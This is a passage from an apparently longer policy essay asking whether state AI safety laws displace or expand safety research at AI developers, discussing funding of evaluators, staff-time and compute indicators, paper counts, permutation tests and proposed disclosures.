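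Two further conditions would help research directly. The Forum asks developers to use several evaluators, each with deep expertise in its own area, which would protect small groups from losing the work to a single large contractor. It also accepts redactions only if they are temporary and protect interests such as security, public safety and intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions in November might well protect such interests, but a time limit would have required the company to release the evidence eventually, perhaps once rivals had caught up and it would no longer help them much.

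### Pooled and public money

Developers could pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators, which would break the direct link between a company and its assessor. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which factories normally arranged and paid for themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for one group of factories. Their auditors were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings rechecked by others. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their emissions.

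The experiment tested the changes together, so the results can't be attributed to the pool alone. The rechecks would be the hardest part to reproduce in AI evaluation, because misalignment is much harder to measure than pollution. The Forum's request that evaluators be free to publish their disagreements is a partial substitute for them.

New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of the office that oversees them, and a similar but larger levy could pay for assessments. If Anthropic's expected $200 million a year went into a pool and the administrators reserved a fifth of it for research that no client had ordered, that research would receive $40 million a year. This is nearly as much as the best case in the table for a company that keeps its markup, and it would not depend on how much of each assessment was research. The administrators could also run one secure facility for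 several small groups, so that each group would not have to pay for its own defences.

Public money also makes evaluators dependent on the government of the day. In September, the White House interrupted the UK AI Security Institute's access to new models, even though the institute's budget was safe. A legislature that controls the fund could also cut it or direct it to whichever risk most recently alarmed voters. Federal law may still pre-empt the state laws needed to create such a levy, so a developer that wants its evaluators to be independent in 2027 will probably have to pay them itself or rely on donors to fund them.

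## Evidence that could tell crowding out from crowding in

Economists studying privacy, accounting and environmental law could often compare hundreds or thousands of firms, many of which had published accounts for years. Researchers studying the AI laws have about five large American developers to compare, and these do not normally publish how their safety staff spend their time. Outsiders can look for indirect signs in papers, job moves and occasional disclosures, but a company could answer much more of the question from its own records.

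### Six indicators

The indicators below should differ depending on whether compliance work displaces safety research or expands it. Counts of compliance hours or framework pages can't distinguish the two, because compliance work grows in either case.

| Indicator | If compliance crowds research out | If compliance crowds research in | How a researcher could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time by task | Research hours fall below their earlier trend | Safety hours rise by more than compliance takes | Staff may log research as compliance, or the reverse |
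| Compute for safety research with no legal deadline | Shrinks, especially before a filing is due | Grows along with compute for mandatory tests | Total compute grows so fast that most uses of it grow |
| Budget that pays for compliance | The safety team's existing budget | New money | Accounts show who paid, not whose time the work took |
| Safety papers on subjects the laws don't cover | Fewer, while papers on mandatory tests increase | Both kinds increase | Companies choose what to publish |
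| Moves between research and documentation posts | Researchers move to reporting jobs and nobody replaces them | Newcomers take the reporting jobs and some later do research | Job titles change in reorganisations |
| Reuse of compliance tools in papers | Only compliance staff use the tools | Other researchers build experiments on them | Companies rarely explain why they built a tool |

Staff time is the most direct indicator, and its timing matters as much as its total. California requires a summary of internal-use risks roughly every three months, so a company could track how its interpretability researchers spend the weeks before and after each one is due. If their research hours dip and then rise above normal, the deadline only delayed the research. If the hours dip and then only return to normal, the company has lost that research time. How people log their time also depends on who will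 read the logs. A safety lead who wants more staff has a reason to log borderline tasks as compliance, while a company that recruits on its research reputation has a reason to log them as research.

The budget indicator is easy to misread, because researchers can lose time to compliance work that the legal department pays for. Anthropic's future annual reports will probably separate research spending from administration, but they are unlikely to separate safety research from other research.

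Among the example tools from the evaluation field, only METR's framework template was a clear response to a legal duty. Reuse of compliance data may be easier to look for. METR already drew on system cards when it compared incidents at four companies, and a researcher could count how many later papers use the incident reports or transparency reports that the state laws require.

### What companies disclose about staff and compute

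The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on each of their safety research teams. Of the five companies that answered the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams.

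Even with complete answers, the survey would not have detected crowding out in which researchers shift only part of their time to compliance, because companies had to count each person once, under their primary team. If every researcher began to spend one day a week on compliance, a company with 200 researchers would lose 40 staff-years of research a year and still report 200 researchers.

Other staff counts are rough. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats a few hundred people, and OpenAI board member Zico Kolter has put the number at OpenAI alone at about 200. Both estimates could be right under different definitions of safety work, so a researcher who used one for 2025 and the other for 2026 might find a large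 change where none had occurred.

Career records are a possible substitute, because people often list their job changes in public. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, notes the employers its contributors have since joined. Five of its 13 authors had moved, including one to the California office that receives companies' safety reports and one to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had gone to OpenAI. These are mostly policy specialists, so their moves don't show that reporting duties took anyone from research. But the same method could track alignment researchers if someone read their job descriptions as well as their titles.

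Compute is the only indicator for which a company has given its own figure. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent in the same week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage is a poor guide to its overall effort on safety. A single week also can't show a trend, and the estimate doesn't separate mandatory tests from voluntary research.

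Repeated estimates would need careful interpretation because total compute is growing so quickly. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Suppose research compute grows from 100 units to 400 in a year while safety's share falls from 6 to 4 percent. Safety compute rises from 6 units to 16, but at the old share it would have reached 24. Crowding out could therefore have left the safety team with 8 fewer units than it would otherwise have had, even though its compute nearly tripled.

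Anthropic has also published something close to a workload figure. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to people, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If each transcript takes a person an hour, the review needs a little more than one full-time employee. The work would take much more time in weeks when a transcript led to a serious investigation. Anthropic runs these monitors voluntarily, but the same reviews would help it find the incidents that California requires it to report.

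### Counting safety papers

The Future of Life Institute's index also has the best published count of safety research by company. The count covers technical work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, such as interpretability, tests of dangerous capabilities and methods for supervising models. It leaves out model cards and papers on hallucinations. The 2026 figures run only to 31 May.

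| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, so the last two years in the table cover the periods before and after it. The four leading American companies published 39 items in 2025, or 3.3 a month, and 23 in the first five months of 2026, or 4.6 a month. Taken at face value, this rise of about 40 percent in the monthly rate would favour crowding in.

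It is weak evidence. If publications arrive at random and the underlying rate hadn't changed, a difference this large would occur about one time in five. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff extended it. They may have judged borderline papers differently than he did. Many papers that came out in early 2026 must also have begun in 2025, before the law applied. There is also no suitable comparison group, because the other companies in the table have only four items among them, too few to show what would have happened without the law.

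The direction of a trend can depend on which papers a source includes. Finke, in *how much of ai labs research is safety*, had an AI model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share of Anthropic's posts fell steadily, while in the institute's list Anthropic's safety output nearly doubled in 2025. Both results may be correct, since a company's safety work can grow while its product news grows faster. But a commenter pointed out that Finke had missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. Another noted that the companies rarely publish research that improves their frontier models, so outsiders cannot calculate safety's true share of research. Finke also warned that a paper in an index and a post on a company's front page are different units.

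A count split by subject would test the two views better than a total. Laws and codes now cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, while work such as the basic theory of alignment has much less to do with any required document. The institute's list is public, so anyone could sort it this way. But it has only 127 items over more than three years, so many subjects would have only one or two a year. Some items would also be hard to classify, such as an interpretability paper that might help a company show that its model isn't deceiving it.

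Earlier trends could also mislead such a study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and found that corporate research was already concentrating on alignment and on testing and evaluation before any of the state laws existed. If the share of papers about testing keeps growing in 2026, the laws may not be the cause. Companies also pay for work that their own lists may miss. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a British government fund for alignment research, and Google DeepMind has a fund that gives outside researchers $5 million to $15 million a year.

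Publication is a poor measure of research when companies are becoming more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the transparency of leading models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. If a company did as much safety research as before but published less of it, compliance work would appear to have crowded out research.

Overall safety grades are even less suitable as evidence. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F. The same California law took effect between the two editions, yet the grades moved in different directions. The grades reflect 37 indicators, including military use and watermarking, only one of which is technical safety research.

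### The thresholds and start dates as experiments

Few developers have revenue close to California's $500 million threshold, and fast-growing ones pass it quickly. A company whose revenue quadruples every year goes from $400 million to $600 million in less than four months. The law also counts the revenue of a company's affiliates, so a small AI developer owned by a large group can have the heavier duties. Its resources would differ from those of an independent start-up with the same number of researchers.

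A more basic problem with the compute threshold is that outsiders often don't know how much compute a company used. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that developers could publish this figure for each model right away. Researchers could then see which companies are just above or below 10^26 operations. A company could still keep a model below the threshold on purpose, much as some small firms stayed small to keep their Sarbanes-Oxley exemption.

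The California, New York and Illinois laws start at different times but cover much the same companies, so the staggered dates offer little basis for comparing firms under a law with firms not yet under one. When one state raises its minimum wage a year before its neighbour, an economist can compare restaurants on either side of the border. But an AI developer has one alignment team and usually one set of safety practices, so New York's law doesn't create a New York group of researchers to compare with an Illinois group. When New York's law begins on 1 January 2027, the largest developers it covers will already have spent a year under California's.

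A change in safety research in early 2027 could come from New York's law, the first part of Illinois's law or the White House accord, because their dates all fall within about a month. The effect of Illinois's audits, due from January 2028, will be easier to isolate because they add a large new duty on a separate date.

The remaining option is to compare each company with its own past, but early preparation can make that comparison misleading. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Suppose a company did 100 staff-years of research a year until California's governor signed the law in September 2025, then dropped to 94 a year while people prepared for the law and stayed there after it took effect. A study that compared the last quarter of 2025 with the first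 quarter of 2026 would find no effect, although the company had lost 6 percent of its research.

The noise in publication counts is also much larger than the effect. In the worked example with half of the compliance work covered by hiring, a company with 200 safety researchers lost 8 staff-years of research, or 4 percent. If it publishes 20 papers a year, as Anthropic did in 2025, it would lose less than one of them, while random variation would move the annual count up or down by four or five. If papers arrive at random, a researcher would need nearly 500 years of counts on each side of the start date to detect the loss reliably.

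The autumn 2026 pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic further complicate these comparisons because they changed research plans for reasons other than the laws.

### The smallest possible p-value

With so few companies, even a very large effect may not be statistically significant. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, which means that a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time if the law had no effect. In small samples, they often calculate the p-value with a permutation test, which repeatedly reassigns the label "regulated" among the companies and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one.

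Suppose only one company of seven is regulated. Its safety research grows by 5 percent, while research at the others grows by 12, 20, 25, 31, 38 and 44 percent. The average growth at the unregulated companies is 28.3 percent, so the gap is 23.3 points. The researcher then treats each of the other companies in turn as the regulated one and recalculates the gap. The largest of these gaps is 22.2 points, for the company whose research grew by 44 percent. The real gap is the largest of the seven, so the p-value is 1/7, or 0.14.

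The p-value of 1/7 is the smallest this test can give. If the regulated company had closed its safety team altogether, the gap would be more than five times as large, but the p-value would be the same. With one regulated company, the researcher would need at least 20 companies in total to reach a p-value of 0.05.

| Regulated companies out of seven | Ways to assign the label | Smallest possible p-value |
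|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the closest to the situation in California, where the law covers all the leading American developers and so leaves no unregulated company among them for comparison. The rows for two and three look more promising, but the test also assumes that every company was equally likely to fall under the law, and lawmakers deliberately chose the largest developers.

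A researcher could do better by ranking companies by how much work a law adds. Anthropic and OpenAI had detailed frameworks long before California required them, so the law probably added less work there than at xAI, where the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, so if ranking them by research growth exactly reversed the ranking by added work, the p-value would be 1/120, or 0.008.

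The weakness of this design is that companies with thin safety practices also differ from the others in other ways. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, a month after California's law took effect, and a change of owner can affect research budgets. With only five companies, one such event can determine the result.

### Comparisons inside a company

A study within one company could include hundreds of people. If 40 of 200 safety researchers help with legal documents, the company could compare how much research they and the other 160 complete over the next year. Managers probably pick people who write well or have a quiet month, so the groups would differ from the start. Drawing lots among the researchers qualified to help could reduce that problem.

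This experiment would measure how much research time compliance takes from individuals, but it would miss any new posts that a law helped the safety team win, because those posts would benefit both groups. A company could run the experiment perfectly, find that the 40 researchers each lost a fifth of their research time, and still not know whether its total research had risen.

### When AI does part of the research

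Staff time is also becoming a worse measure of research. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and IT之家 reported that Anthropic estimated Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it can do most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. People still worked on every task Anthropic measured, but the division of labour changed greatly within the first year of California's law.

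Suppose compliance takes 8 staff-years from a team of 200 while AI tools make each researcher 25 percent more productive. The remaining 192 researchers then do as much as 240 did before. Research has grown by 20 percent, but it would have grown by 25 percent without the law, so compliance has still crowded some out. A study that looked only at whether research grew would miss this. A study of headcount could just as easily make the opposite mistake, attributing slower hiring to the law when a company hired fewer safety researchers because agents could do their work.

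A researcher could correct for this if companies measured AI's contribution to safety research separately, but Anthropic's published figure covers AI development as a whole. According to IT之家, staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. The method is a sensible start, but Claude may be too generous in judging AI's work, and few outsiders could repeat the study without the internal records.

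### The least a company would have to disclose

A useful study would need five figures for each month, going back to at least two years before the first law took effect.

| Monthly figure | What a researcher could estimate from it | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff by role, with hires and departures | How many people the company hired to cover compliance | Rivals could use it for recruitment |
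| Share of safety staff's time on legally required work, and how much of that is also research | The size of the burden and of joint work | Recording time takes time |
| Safety compute, with and without a legal deadline | Whether mandatory tests displace other experiments | It reveals research strategy |
| Which department paid for compliance | Whether the safety budget bore the cost | Internal accounts are confidential |
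| When work on each law began | Where the "before" period ends | Lawyers may fear that it looks like an admission of earlier gaps |

The evidence in the third row would be the hardest to produce, but *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) already describes most of the system needed. It proposes that companies log every computing job with its owner, chips, duration and purpose, then publish the totals every two weeks. Companies would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, and a third-party auditor would check the disclosure. The paper suggests putting these disclosures first in the safety frameworks that California requires, where a false statement can break the law, and later in financial reports, where the penalties are stronger.

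Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify that companies are slowing capability research, so it would need changes to measure crowding out. They classify any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. A good deal of alignment work would therefore be left out of the safety figures. Each job would need two more labels, one showing whether it is safety research and one showing whether it is tied to a legal deadline.

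Precision is also a problem. In their illustrative company, only 4 percent of compute goes to research with little effect on capabilities. They estimate that thorough auditing could limit errors to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the error would be larger than the share being measured, and a study could not detect a shift of a point or two.

Companies would object most strongly to publishing figures on their safety research, including compute, on competitive grounds, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of the evidence behind METR's November assessment. A company could address much of this concern by publishing an index, with January 2025 set to 100, that showed how fast its safety research had grown without revealing its size. It could also give the raw numbers to an outside evaluator, who would publish only the estimates and, like METR in November,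 a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

The objection about time is reasonable if companies use year-round timesheets. At 15 minutes a week for each of 200 safety staff, a year's records would take about 2,400 hours, which is within the chatbots' estimates for first-year compliance with New York's draft law. Recording only two weeks in each quarter would take about 400 hours. The sample would have to include some weeks just before filing deadlines and some well away from them, and staff should not choose the weeks.

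Anthropic weakened its own case for secrecy in September, when it published its compute and automation figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also plans to let embedded evaluators monitor those figures. Its chief executive has written that "the public deserves to know what is going on", and Altman has said that OpenAI wants to be "extremely transparent", but neither statement commits a company to publish how its safety researchers spend their time. California could also ask for more detail, since Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state has not yet made.

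Nobody can reconstruct reliable time records later, so it matters when disclosure starts. A company that started in January 2027 would have a year of figures from before the first Illinois audit, but nothing from before California's law apart from whatever payroll and computing logs it had happened to keep.
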